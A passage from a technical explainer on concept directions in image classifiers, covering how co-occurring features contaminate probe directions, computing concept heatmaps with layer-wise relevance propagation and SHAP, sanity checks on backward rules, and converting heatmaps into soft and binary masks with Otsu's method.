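A direction can rank images containing the artifact highly without standing for the artifact. Pacemakers are more common in patients with enlarged hearts, so a direction that responded partly to heart size would rank many pacemaker images highly, and its concept heatmap would mark the heart.

The difference of means offers no protection here. Brightness cancelled out in the two-activation example because it was equally common in both groups. Now suppose that a companion appears in a share *p₁* of the images with the artifact and *p₀* of those without, and that each feature adds a fixed vector to the activations. The difference of means is then

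$$\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-} = h_{\text{artifact}} + (p_1 - p_0)\, h_{\text{companion}}$$

More images will not remove the second term, because it comes from a real difference between the groups.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much of a typical concept direction comes from things that tend to appear with the object. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and took 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, from a collection of photographs with the objects outlined. For each object they trained a probe, a linear classifier on the network's activations, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then ran the probe on new photographs without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. These false positives became the positive examples for a second probe, so the second probe for "horse" was trained without any photographs of horses.

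On new photographs, half of which contained the object, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%. Guessing would give 50%. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. The most similar pair of different objects that the study lists, "countertop" and "toilet", had a similarity of 0.54.

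The 0.62 probably overstates the problem somewhat. The first probe selected the false positives, so a second probe trained to recognise them will tend to point the same way. Some of the features the two probes share may also belong to the object. The false positives for "dog" included other animals, and legs and fur are part of a dog even if they do not distinguish it from a cat. The 74% is stronger evidence of the problem. A direction can find most horses without any horse in its training data, so high accuracy is weak evidence of what the direction represents.

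Pictures of what the directions respond to suggest that the background is a major source. Directions for "car" also responded to roads and vegetation, those for "boat" to water, and those for "horse" to grass or hay.

### Measuring how well a direction matches its concept

To measure the effect, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test photograph with a random picture that did not contain the object. They also computed a segmentation score, which is the share of positive contributions to the probe's output that comes from positions inside the object's outline. Each position's contribution can be calculated because the output is a sum over positions.

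The comparison covers five kinds of probe. Two are an ordinary classifier and the difference of means. A segmentation probe is trained on outlines, with weights fitted so that the contribution at each position predicts whether the object is there. A mixed direction averages the directions from the classifier and the segmentation probe, and a joint probe is trained for classification and segmentation together. Each table cell gives the result with separate weights for every position, followed by the result with pooling.

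| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 / 0.848 | 0.551 / 0.571 | 0.161 / 0.186 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 / 0.823 | 0.535 / 0.539 | 0.143 / 0.155 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 / 0.728 | 0.590 / 0.607 | 0.231 / 0.225 |
| Mixed | 0.831 / 0.848 | 0.571 / 0.586 | 0.193 / 0.205 |
| Joint | 0.815 / 0.821 | 0.544 / 0.547 | 0.147 / 0.152 |

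With random backgrounds, the ordinary classifier drops from 0.83 to 0.55, not far above guessing. Some of that drop may occur because an object pasted onto an unrelated scene looks unlike anything in the network's training data, which could disturb its activations in other ways. The segmentation scores support the same conclusion without altering any image. Even the best probe has less than a quarter of its positive contributions inside the object. However, these scores partly reflect the object's size, because a map spread evenly over the picture would score the object's share of the area.

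Pooling improved 14 of the 15 figures. The segmentation probe lost the least accuracy when the backgrounds changed but was the least accurate on ordinary photographs. It tended to pick up textures, such as shiny metal for "car", which help locate a car but are less distinctive than wheels.

The difference of means has the lowest accuracy on random backgrounds but did well in *Navigating Neural Space* because the two studies test different things. An experimenter who inserts a timestamp decides which images get it, so few other features correlate with it. The main problem is then unrelated variation, which averages out. Cars in photographs nearly always appear with roads, and averaging does not remove that correlation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 10 to 250 per group. The classifiers kept improving with more images, while the difference of means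 was accurate with few images and then stopped improving. One image of a car in a living room can shift a classifier's boundary but barely changes an average over a hundred cars.

Real artifacts probably fall between inserted timestamps and cars. For example, a band-aid can appear on any skin, but in the labelled skin images it appears only with ordinary moles.

### Choosing negatives, layer and probe

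The band-aid example suggests taking the images without the artifact from the same class as the images with it. If they come from all eight lesion types, the difference between the two groups includes the difference between moles and other lesions. It also makes sense to match the groups on anything else that could accompany the artifact, such as the hospital or the scanner.

The refinement loop supplies good negatives at no extra cost. A high-scoring image in which the person finds no artifact usually contains something that the direction has confused with it. Adding such images to the negative group, known as hard negative mining, gives a classifier a reason to ignore the confusing feature. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend exploring this. They tried another remedy themselves, which was to subtract from the ordinary direction *v* the part that it shares with the false-positive direction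 *u*:

$$v' = v - (u \cdot v)\,u$$

Both vectors have length 1. For "car", the pictures generated from the new direction showed far less vegetation and road. The group judged the result by eye. The subtraction could also remove legitimate features that the object shares with its false positives.

Pairs of images that differ only in the artifact are better still, because features that usually accompany the artifact then appear equally in the images with and without it. Such pairs are easy to make when the artifact is an inserted timestamp. Pahde and colleagues made them for real band-aids by cutting the band-aids out of some images and pasting them onto others. They found the outlines automatically with concept heatmaps, so an error in the initial direction used to make the heatmaps can carry over into the pairs.

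Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to choosing the layer. Concepts are usually easier to separate in later layers, but when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how a network's 1,000 class outputs respond to the direction for "dog", they found several late layers where it did not noticeably favour dog breeds. An analyst can compare layers by hiding or replacing the background, or by checking how much of the direction's response falls on the artifact in a few images where it has been outlined by hand.

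One could also use those outlines to train a segmentation or mixed probe, at least for objects such as rulers and band-aids. Raised brightness has no outline, so for an artifact like that the main defence is to match the two groups carefully.

### Separating entangled directions

If the analyst knows which features accompany the artifact, they can learn all the directions together and push them apart. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) tried this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for 40 attributes. When learned separately, the directions for attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie", are similar. Attributes that rarely occur together also interfere with each other. In concept heatmaps for "blond hair", neckties had negative relevance because people with blond hair in these pictures seldom wear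 them.

The method adds a penalty to the usual objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \| C C^{\top} - I \|_F^2$$

Each row of *C* is one direction, scaled to length 1, so *CCᵀ* contains the cosine similarities between all pairs. The identity matrix *I* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *CCᵀ* and *I*, and it is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. A larger *α* gives the penalty more weight, and the analyst can also give extra weight to particular pairs.

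Forcing the directions too strongly to be perpendicular can stop them from representing their attributes. Erogullari and colleagues therefore tracked how well each direction still separated images with and without its attribute. In VGG16, values of *α* between 0.0001 and 1 made the directions fully perpendicular and slightly raised the average AUC, while much larger values made the average AUC fall sharply. Some directions got worse even when the average improved. In one run, the direction for "pale skin" improved the most and the one for "young" deteriorated the most.

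They then built a case in which the artifact, a timestamp, had a known companion, a white box. They put the timestamp on 40% of the portraits labelled blond and 0.5% of the others, and added the box at a random position to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. By the formula for companions, the difference of means for the timestamp should contain about 0.4 of the box's direction. As predicted, the concept heatmap highlighted the box as well as the timestamp. After they pushed the directions apart, the heatmap focused on the timestamp, and a larger share of its relevance fell in the timestamp's true region. Removing the new direction from the network also reduced accuracy on clean images less than removing the original one.

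This worked because the experimenters had labels for the box. A co-occurring feature that nobody has noticed has no row in *C*, so the penalty cannot separate it from the artifact. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the penalty may do little to narrow the choice unless the analyst trains many directions together. The penalty also assumes that different concepts should be perpendicular. A network may use some of the same units for a white box and for white digits, in which case the accurate directions would overlap.

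## Computing a heatmap for a concept direction

A high bias score suggests that an image contains the artifact, and a concept heatmap shows where it is. LRP is the usual way to compute this heatmap in a convolutional network. It has several rules for sharing relevance, and the choice of rule affects how far the heatmap can be trusted.

### How LRP shares out relevance

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP. At each step back from the output, it takes the relevance *R_j* of a unit *j* and divides it among the units that feed into *j*. When the network processed the image, unit *i* contributed *z_ij = a_i w_ij* to unit *j*, which is its activation times the connecting weight. The basic rule gives unit *i* a share in proportion to that contribution:

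$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$$

Here *b_j* is unit *j*'s bias term, a constant that the network adds to the sum; it is unrelated to the bias score. Unit *i*'s relevance is the total of the shares it receives from all the units above it. Most convolutional networks apply ReLU to these sums, which replaces negative values with zero. Relevance passes through ReLU unchanged, so ReLU needs no separate rule.

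A layer with two lower units, two upper units and no bias terms is enough to show the arithmetic. The lower units have activations 2 and 1. Their weights to upper unit A are 1 and 2, and their weights to upper unit B are 2 and −1.

| | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower unit 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Lower unit 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

Suppose A has relevance 2 and B has relevance 6. A's relevance splits evenly, so each unit gets 1. Unit 1 contributed 4/3 of B's total, so it gets 8 from B. Unit 2 reduced that total, so it gets −2. Unit 1 then has relevance 9 and unit 2 has −1, which sum to 8, the same as before the step.

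In LRP, this property is called conservation. Bach and colleagues make it the defining constraint of the method, but they also show that it does not guarantee a meaningful heatmap. For example, dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would preserve the total, but it would give every input the same sign as the output, so no pixel could count against the prediction.

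The basic rule is unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions to B were 4 and −3.99, the total would be 0.01, and the two lower units would get 400 and −399 times B's relevance. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With *ε* = 1, the lower units in the example get 6.8 and −0.7, which add up to 6.1, and the other 1.9 is lost. Bias terms also absorb relevance, or sometimes add it, so in a real network the pixels' relevance usually adds up only roughly to the starting value.

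Other rules favour positive contributions. The positive-only rule (*z⁺*) leaves out negative ones. In the example, it gives all of B's relevance to unit 1, so the lower units end up with 7 and 1. The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by *α* and *β*. The gamma rule boosts positive weights by a factor that depends on *γ*, and *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that it approaches the positive-only rule as *γ* grows without limit.

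Practitioners often combine rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with *ε* = 1 for the final classification layer and the αβ rule for the convolutional layers. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), combinations have produced heatmaps that match a model's behaviour better than those from any single rule.

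The pixels themselves sometimes need a special rule. Under the basic rule a pixel with value 0 receives no relevance, which is awkward when the artifact is black. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, describe a rule that replaces the contribution *x_i w_ij* with

$$x_i w_{ij} - l\, w_{ij}^{+} - u\, w_{ij}^{-}$$

where *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest possible pixel values, and *w⁺* and *w⁻* are the positive and negative parts of the weight. A black pixel can then receive relevance through its negative weights, because a brighter pixel there would have lowered the unit's total.

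### Starting from the bias score

The bias score *s = h · a(x)* is what a unit with weights *h* and no bias term would compute from the activations in layer *l*. One can therefore imagine attaching such a unit to layer *l* and asking LRP to explain its output. The extra unit starts with relevance *s*. Activation *a_i* contributed *a_i h_i* to it, so the basic rule gives

$$R_i = \frac{a_i h_i}{s}\, s = a_i h_i$$

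or, for the whole layer at once,

$$R_l(x) = a_l(x) \circ h_l$$

where ∘ means multiplying element by element. The score cancels out, so this starting point causes no trouble even when *s* is zero. From there, LRP continues down to the pixels as usual. Pahde and colleagues introduced the step in this form in *Reveal to Revise*, and noted that it amounts to explaining the output of the linear classifier that defines the direction.

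The analyst runs the image through the network as far as layer *l*, multiplies the activations by *h*, and starts the backward pass there. This doesn't use the layers above *l* or require the analyst to choose a class. The same procedure works for a single unit, since a unit is also a direction.

For networks built only from linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each pixel by a gradient:

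$$R_p = x_p\, \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_p}$$

The gradient measures how fast the bias score changes as a pixel's value changes. Any software that can train a network can compute it, so a gradient heatmap is the easiest concept heatmap to produce, but it tends to be noisy.

### An example on a two-by-two grid

Suppose layer *l* has two maps, called channels, each with four positions. Channel 1 responds to timestamps and channel 2 to ordinary tissue. The concept direction is *h* = (0.9, −0.1).

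| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 × channel 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| −0.1 × channel 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Concept heatmap | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

The last row adds up the two rows above it. Nearly all the relevance lies at the bottom right, where the timestamp is. The sum, 3.1, is the bias score if the score adds up activations over all positions.

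That proviso matters because Pahde and colleagues fit their directions on the highest value in each channel. In this image the highest values are 4 and 2, so the bias score becomes 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.4. LRP passes each channel's relevance back to the position that supplied the maximum, which gives the heatmap (0, −0.2, 0, 3.6), and its values sum to the score. An analyst could also ignore the pooling and multiply every position by *h*. This gives the original heatmap, which sums to 3.1 instead of 3.4. The formula *a ∘ h* fits both versions, so it helps to state which one a heatmap uses.

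The difference is larger when the artifact covers more than one position. If the timestamp extended to the bottom left and channel 1 were (0, 0, 3, 4), multiplying every position by *h* would give 2.6 at the bottom left and 3.5 at the bottom right. The version that follows the maximum would still give 0 and 3.6, missing half of the timestamp. A real layer has hundreds of channels that peak in different places, so this version usually misses less. Still, multiplying every position is probably better for covering the whole artifact.

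### Comparing concept heatmaps with class relevance

Suppose the "disease" score is the sum of all the activations in both channels, 4 + 5 = 9. The class relevance at this layer is then (1, 2, 1, 5). If retraining set the weight on channel 1 to zero and changed nothing else, the classifier would no longer use the timestamp detector. The score would fall to 5, and the class relevance would become (1, 2, 1, 1). The concept heatmap would stay the same because neither *a* nor *h* would have changed. A clear concept heatmap is therefore not evidence that the artifact affected the prediction.

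Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method with which Achtibat and colleagues produced their unit heatmaps, does depend on the class. It runs LRP from a class score, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of selected units and sets the rest to zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\; \delta_j\; R_j(x), \qquad \delta_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if unit } j \text{ is in the set } \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

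All layers without a selection let everything through. The table shows what happens to each kind of map in the example.

| | Class uses channel 1 | Class ignores channel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 9 | 5 |
| Class relevance | (1, 2, 1, 5) | (1, 2, 1, 1) |
| CRP through channel 1 | (0, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Concept heatmap | (−0.1, −0.2, −0.1, 3.5) | (−0.1, −0.2, −0.1, 3.5) |

Because relevance is conserved, the sum of a CRP map measures how much of the class score passed through the selected units. In the first column, this sum is 4 out of 9. Achtibat and colleagues used such sums on a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary class heatmap highlighted the head. CRP separated a red spot and a black eye on the head from dotted plumage on the body, and the dots were the most relevant feature.

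CRP selects whole units, so it is hard to use for an artifact like raised brightness, which no single unit detects well in most layers. Filtering through the unit that responds to both lettering and whiskers would show whichever of the two mattered for the class. The concept heatmap is usually better for outlining an artifact. An analyst can then use CRP on the units with the largest entries in *h* to see whether much class relevance passes through them.

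### Stopping at the layer

A backward pass is not strictly necessary in a convolutional network, because the layer's activations are already arranged on a grid. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues multiply the activations by the direction, add up the channels, and stop. Their concept localisation map also includes the bias term *b* of the linear classifier, which they spread evenly over the *H × W* positions:

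$$\phi^{*} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_{c} v_c \circ z_c$$

Here *v_c* and *z_c* are the direction's weights and the activations for channel *c*. The heatmap's values sum to *v · z + b*, whose sign determines whether the classifier detects the concept. Bach and colleagues used the same method in 2015 to explain a simple linear classifier.

Including *b* changes which positions count as evidence. If *b* were −2 in the example, each position would lose 0.5 and the map would become (−0.6, −0.7, −0.6, 3.0), with a sum of 1.1. A position would then have to contribute more than 0.5 to count in favour of the timestamp. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that without this shift, a map can have the same sign everywhere and be uninformative. But the shift can also cause this problem, as *b* = +2 would make all four positions in the example positive. The group mentions subtracting each activation's average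 over a set of background images instead, but this requires choosing a suitable set.

Displaying the map involves enlarging it to the size of the image, smoothing it, and keeping only the positive values. The main drawback is low resolution. Each of the 49 positions near the end of ResNet50 corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide in the usual 224 × 224 pixel image, which is enough to show which corner contains a timestamp but not to trace its digits. A position can also respond to parts of the image outside its own square, because each convolution combines neighbouring positions.

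Visual-TCAV (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a difference-of-means direction. It combines a saliency map for the concept with a separate estimate of how much the concept contributed to a class score, so it partly overlaps with both concept heatmaps and CRP.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its layers exchange information between patches through attention, which uses weights calculated from the image to set how strongly each patch influences the others. LRP's basic rule assumes fixed weights, so it does not apply directly to attention.

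Concept directions in transformers raise two further problems. First, transformers often collect the information for the final decision in a class token, an extra list of numbers that belongs to no patch. For a direction in the class token, *a ∘ h* contains no positions, so the heatmap depends entirely on tracing relevance back to the image. Second, the values at the end of the network can be negative, because no ReLU comes before them. Pahde and colleagues caution that the size of such an activation does not show how strongly a concept is present. In a ReLU network, *a_i* is never negative, so *a_i h_i* takes the sign of *h_i*. In a transformer, *a_i* and *h_i* can both be negative, which gives positive relevance.

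Pahde and colleagues judged that no backward method was reliable enough for transformers, and used SHAP instead. SHAP treats the network as a black box. They first divided the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and then measured how the bias score depended on each one. The value for superpixel *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[s(S \cup \{i\}) - s(S)\big]$$

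where *n* is the number of superpixels and *s(S)* is the bias score when only the superpixels in *S* are visible. The formula averages the effect of revealing superpixel *i* over every order in which one could reveal them all.

The sum is short when there are only two superpixels. Suppose the bias score is 0.5 with both hidden, 2.5 with only the first visible, 0.7 with only the second visible, and 3.1 with both visible. Revealing the first adds 2.0 or 2.4, depending on the order, so its value is the average, 2.2. Revealing the second adds 0.2 or 0.6, so its value is 0.4. Together, the two values account for the whole rise from 0.5 to 3.1. With 50 superpixels there are about a quadrillion combinations, so software has to estimate the values from a sample.

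SHAP doesn't require a choice of backward rules, but it gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value. If the white digits of a timestamp fall into the same superpixel as part of the dark background, the heatmap marks both. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the regions in advance greatly limits what the method can localise. The result also depends on what replaces the hidden regions, since a grey or blurred patch can itself affect the activations.

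Two newer methods apply LRP to transformers. AttnLRP (2024) added rules for attention layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which passes relevance back through the graph of operations that software such as PyTorch records to compute gradients. Because it handles one operation at a time, it does not need a new implementation for each type of network. Both methods could in principle start from a bias score, since multiplying the activations by *h* is one more operation. Transformers trained on images with inserted timestamps would make a good test, because the SHAP heatmaps are available for comparison and the true region is known.

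### Do the backward rules preserve the direction?

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on what it is supposed to explain. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for this. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer, to see whether the heatmaps changed. Some hardly changed, even though the network's output no longer meant anything.

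Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several versions of LRP fail the check and worked out why. Under the positive-only rule, each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. When many such matrices are multiplied together, the product approaches a matrix of rank one:

$$C = Z_1^{+} Z_2^{+} \cdots Z_k^{+} \approx c\,\gamma^{\top}, \qquad C v \approx (\gamma^{\top} v)\, c$$

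Every starting vector *v* produces the same pattern *c*, varying only in strength or sign. For a concept heatmap, the starting vector is *a ∘ h*. If the product has fully collapsed, the heatmaps for "timestamp" and "insertion tube" would look alike.

The small layer from the beginning of this section shows how quickly this can happen. In a stack of ten layers that all divide relevance as that one does, the relevance can start entirely on the first unit or entirely on the second. Under the positive-only rule, the first unit's share after one step is 0.5 if the relevance starts on the first unit and 1 if it starts on the second. After two steps the shares are 0.75 and 0.5, and after ten they differ by about 0.001. Under the basic rule, which allows negative shares, the difference after ten steps is still about 0.16.

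Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in trained networks by passing random vectors back from a chosen layer and comparing the results. Computing a concept heatmap is the same operation with *a ∘ h* in place of the random vector. They used 200 ImageNet photographs and five random vectors for each. In VGG16 and ResNet50, nearly all the modified rules aligned the vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. An αβ rule that gave more weight to negative contributions (*α* = 5, *β* = 4) converged less in VGG16, but they found that large values of *α* and *β* also make heatmaps noisy.

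Two methods, the basic rule and DeepLIFT, did not converge. DeepLIFT explains the difference between the output for an image and the output for a reference, such as a blurred copy. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that feature, DeepLIFT converged too.

Combining rules helps only partly. With the basic rule in the final dense layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers, the heatmaps for VGG16 responded to changes in the later layers. But mostly whole areas became brighter or dimmer, while the fine structure within them stayed the same. A concept heatmap that uses such rules may therefore show the artifact in the right place but also show details that have little to do with the direction. In ResNet50, combining the rules did not prevent the collapse.

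Several researchers have disputed what the sanity checks prove. Zheng and colleagues cite work showing that the outcome depends on the task, on noise, and on how researchers process the heatmaps. They also summarise *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), by Binder and colleagues, which found that the checks rank attribution methods differently from tests that hide relevant pixels and measure the effect on the prediction. Randomising the later layers tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so units with large activations still contribute strongly, which may partly explain why a heatmap changes little.

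This is a reasonable defence against the original check, which randomises the network's weights. It doesn't cover the test with random starting vectors, which leaves the weights unchanged and matters most for concept heatmaps. A concept heatmap would fail the original check anyway, because randomising the layers above *l* cannot affect it.

Zheng and colleagues accept that the heatmaps are insensitive but argue that the modified rules recover the input information that the network uses, not a score for each pixel. Their analysis covers only the positive-only version of LRP and three related methods. They prove that, for a network with one hidden layer and random weights, the heatmap approaches the image itself as the number of units grows. This explains why the heatmaps look so clear, but it also means that a heatmap could show a crisp outline of a ruler even if the network has never learned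 about rulers.

In the white-box experiment by Erogullari and colleagues, the timestamp's heatmaps changed after they separated the two directions. This is some evidence that information about a direction can survive the backward pass, since a complete collapse would have left the heatmaps identical. How much information survives probably depends on the rules and on how many layers lie below *l*, since each layer adds another matrix to the product.

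An analyst can check whether a heatmap depends on the concept direction by computing heatmaps for the same image with the artifact's direction, a direction for another concept, and a random direction. If all three mark the same pixels, the backward rules are probably responsible. Switching to the basic rule would then give a noisier map, and stopping at layer *l* would give a coarser one, but both would still depend on the direction.

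## Turning heatmaps into soft and binary masks, and checking them

A concept heatmap gives every pixel a number. Some of these numbers are negative, and their size depends on the network, the layer and the length of the concept direction. To cut out a timestamp, or penalise a network for relying on it, an analyst first has to convert these numbers into a mask, either soft (each pixel gets a weight from 0 to 1) or binary (each pixel is included or excluded).

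### Soft masks

LRP assigns relevance to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and adding the three gives one number per pixel. If the concept direction points towards the artifact, a mask needs only the positive numbers. The simplest soft mask sets negative relevance to zero and divides by the largest value in the image:

$$m_p = \frac{\max(R_p, 0)}{\max_q R_q}$$

The two-by-two timestamp heatmap (−0.1, −0.2, −0.1, 3.5) becomes (0, 0, 0, 1).

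It is worth looking at the negative values before discarding them. In the heatmaps for "blond hair", negative relevance on neckties was a sign that the direction had absorbed a second attribute, and a soft mask would have hidden it. *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation* (2020) keeps both signs by making one mask for positive contributions and another for negative ones. It rescales the map to values *A* between 0 and 1, then applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

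$$m_p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (A_p - \alpha)}}$$

Here *α* is the value that receives a weight of one half, and *γ* controls how sharply the weights change around it. With *α* = 0.5 and *γ* = 10, the values 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.27 and 0.73. With *γ* = 50 they become 0.01 and 0.99, which is nearly a binary mask.

Rescaling a heatmap to the range 0 to 1 puts zero relevance at 0.25 if the original values run from −1 to 3, but at 0.5 if they run from −3 to 3. A fixed *α* therefore means something different in each image, unless the analyst removes the negative values first.

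LRP heatmaps are often speckled. An optional Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which joins the strokes of a timestamp into one patch. The filter also blurs the boundary and weakens thin structures such as the tick marks on a ruler.

A soft mask preserves the relative strength of the pixels within one image, but dividing by the image's own maximum removes the overall level. If an image without a timestamp has the heatmap (−0.1, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1), its soft mask is also (0, 0, 0, 1), although its strongest relevance is 35 times weaker. *ConEx* (2026) avoids this by dividing every map for a concept by the same reference value, taken from the average of the examples that contain the concept. With a reference of 3.5, the last weight in the image without a timestamp would be 0.03 instead of 1.

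### Otsu's method

Making a binary mask requires a threshold. Pahde and colleagues use Otsu's method, a standard technique for separating an object from its background that dates from the 1970s. It tries every possible threshold *t* and keeps the one that maximises the between-class variance,

$$\sigma_b^2(t) = q_1 q_2\,(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$$

where *q₁* and *q₂* are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and *μ₁* and *μ₂* are their mean values. The squared term rewards a large gap between the two means. The product *q₁q₂* is largest when the groups are equal in size, so it discourages splitting off a handful of extreme pixels.

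Ten pixels with relevances 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9 are enough to show the calculation.

| Cut between | Shares below and above | Means below and above | Between-class variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0, 4.14 | 3.60 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 6.5 | 8.64 |
| 2 and 7 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.71, 8 | 11.15 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.5, 8.5 | 7.84 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.22, 9 | 4.13 |

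The cut between 2 and 7 gives the largest between-class variance, so the mask contains the pixels with values 7, 8 and 9. Wherever the cut falls, the between-class variance and the variance within the two groups add up to 11.69, the total variance of the ten values. Maximising the between-class variance therefore minimises the within-group variance, which is 0.54 here.

Balarini and Nesmachnow (2016), in *A C++ Implementation of Otsu's Image Segmentation Method*, sort the pixels into 256 levels and test each level as a threshold, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of pixels. They also point out that the method ignores where pixels are. As a result, distant patches with similar values end up in the same group. This helps when hair breaks a ruler into pieces, but it also lets in unrelated specks.

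Multiplying the soft mask by a constant doesn't change the binary mask, but setting negative relevance to zero can change it a great deal. Suppose that, of ten pixels, three have relevance −9, six have 0 and one has 5. The best threshold for the raw values lies between −9 and 0, so the mask contains seven pixels. With the negatives set to zero, the mask contains only the pixel with 5.

### Other ways to set the threshold

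A fixed percentile is simpler than Otsu's method. Keeping the top 30% of the ten pixels gives the same mask, but keeping the top 10% leaves only the pixel with value 9. A fixed percentile works when the artifact's size is known and constant, as with an inserted timestamp. If an artifact covers 2% of the image, a top-10% mask is at least 80% background, even with a perfect heatmap.

*CFM* (2026) instead adds pixels to the mask, strongest first, until they account for 90% of the map's total relevance. The mask's size therefore adapts to the artifact's, but faint background pixels can together hold enough relevance that some are included. In the ten-pixel example, the 7, 8 and 9 make up 83% of the total, so the mask would also include the 2 and at least one of the 1s.

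A low threshold catches more of the object but also more false positives, and a high threshold catches less of both. *OASIC* (2026), which marks objects that block the view of what a classifier should recognise, describes this trade-off and uses Otsu's method to set the threshold for each image. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) compares Otsu's method with two fixed brightness thresholds and with k-means, a clustering algorithm, and finds Otsu's method the most robust across six collections of test images. However, those maps came from image generators asked to draw a high-contrast mask, so most pixels were already close to one of two values, which is rarely true of concept heatmaps.

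*A Generalization of Otsu's Method and Minimum Error Thresholding* shows that Otsu's method and a weighted percentile rule are special cases of one algorithm, with a continuous range of settings between them. An analyst who knows roughly how large band-aids are could therefore use that knowledge to guide the threshold without fixing the mask's size.

Small artifacts need particular attention because relevance often spills into their surroundings. *Segment What It Can Draw* (2026) deals with this problem in maps of skin lesions, where patches near the lesion receive intermediate scores. In an example with 100 pixels, 80 background pixels score 0, 15 spill-over pixels score 4, and 5 lesion pixels score 10. Otsu's method chooses the cut with the highest between-class variance, which is 4.84 for a cut below the spill-over and 4.17 for a cut above it. It therefore chooses the lower cut, and the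 mask is four times as large as the lesion. If the lesion covers 10 pixels and the background 75, the variances are 7.68 and 7.84, so the method chooses the higher cut and the mask covers only the lesion.

*Segment What It Can Draw* addresses this by looking for three groups and keeping only the highest if it is clearly separate from the rest. Otherwise, it uses two groups. The cutoff for "clearly separate" comes from applying Otsu's method a second time, to the separation scores of a whole pool of images. Concept heatmaps from late layers would probably benefit from the same approach, since each position there also responds to its surroundings.

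### Cleaning up by shape

Thresholds act on each pixel separately, so the raw mask usually needs cleaning up. *AnomalyNCD* (2024), which looks for defects in industrial products, notes that Otsu's method and similar techniques tend to leave scattered false regions, and keeps only the main region. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) discards masks that have too few pixels or cover too much of the image, and merges those that largely overlap.

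These rules make assumptions about the artifact. Keeping only the largest region is reasonable for a single band-aid, but it would delete half of a timestamp that prints the date and time in separate corners, and most of a row of ink dots around a lesion. Dropping only regions below a minimum size is safer. A maximum size can help flag errors, because a ruler mask that covers 60% of the image is probably wrong.

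Heatmaps can also be filtered before thresholding. *Detection and Localization of Image Forgeries using Resampling Features and Deep Learning* (2017) smooths its heatmaps with an edge-preserving filter, then assigns pixels with values between the histogram's two peaks to one side or the other according to their neighbours. This takes account of pixel position, which Otsu's method ignores.

### Which mask suits which use

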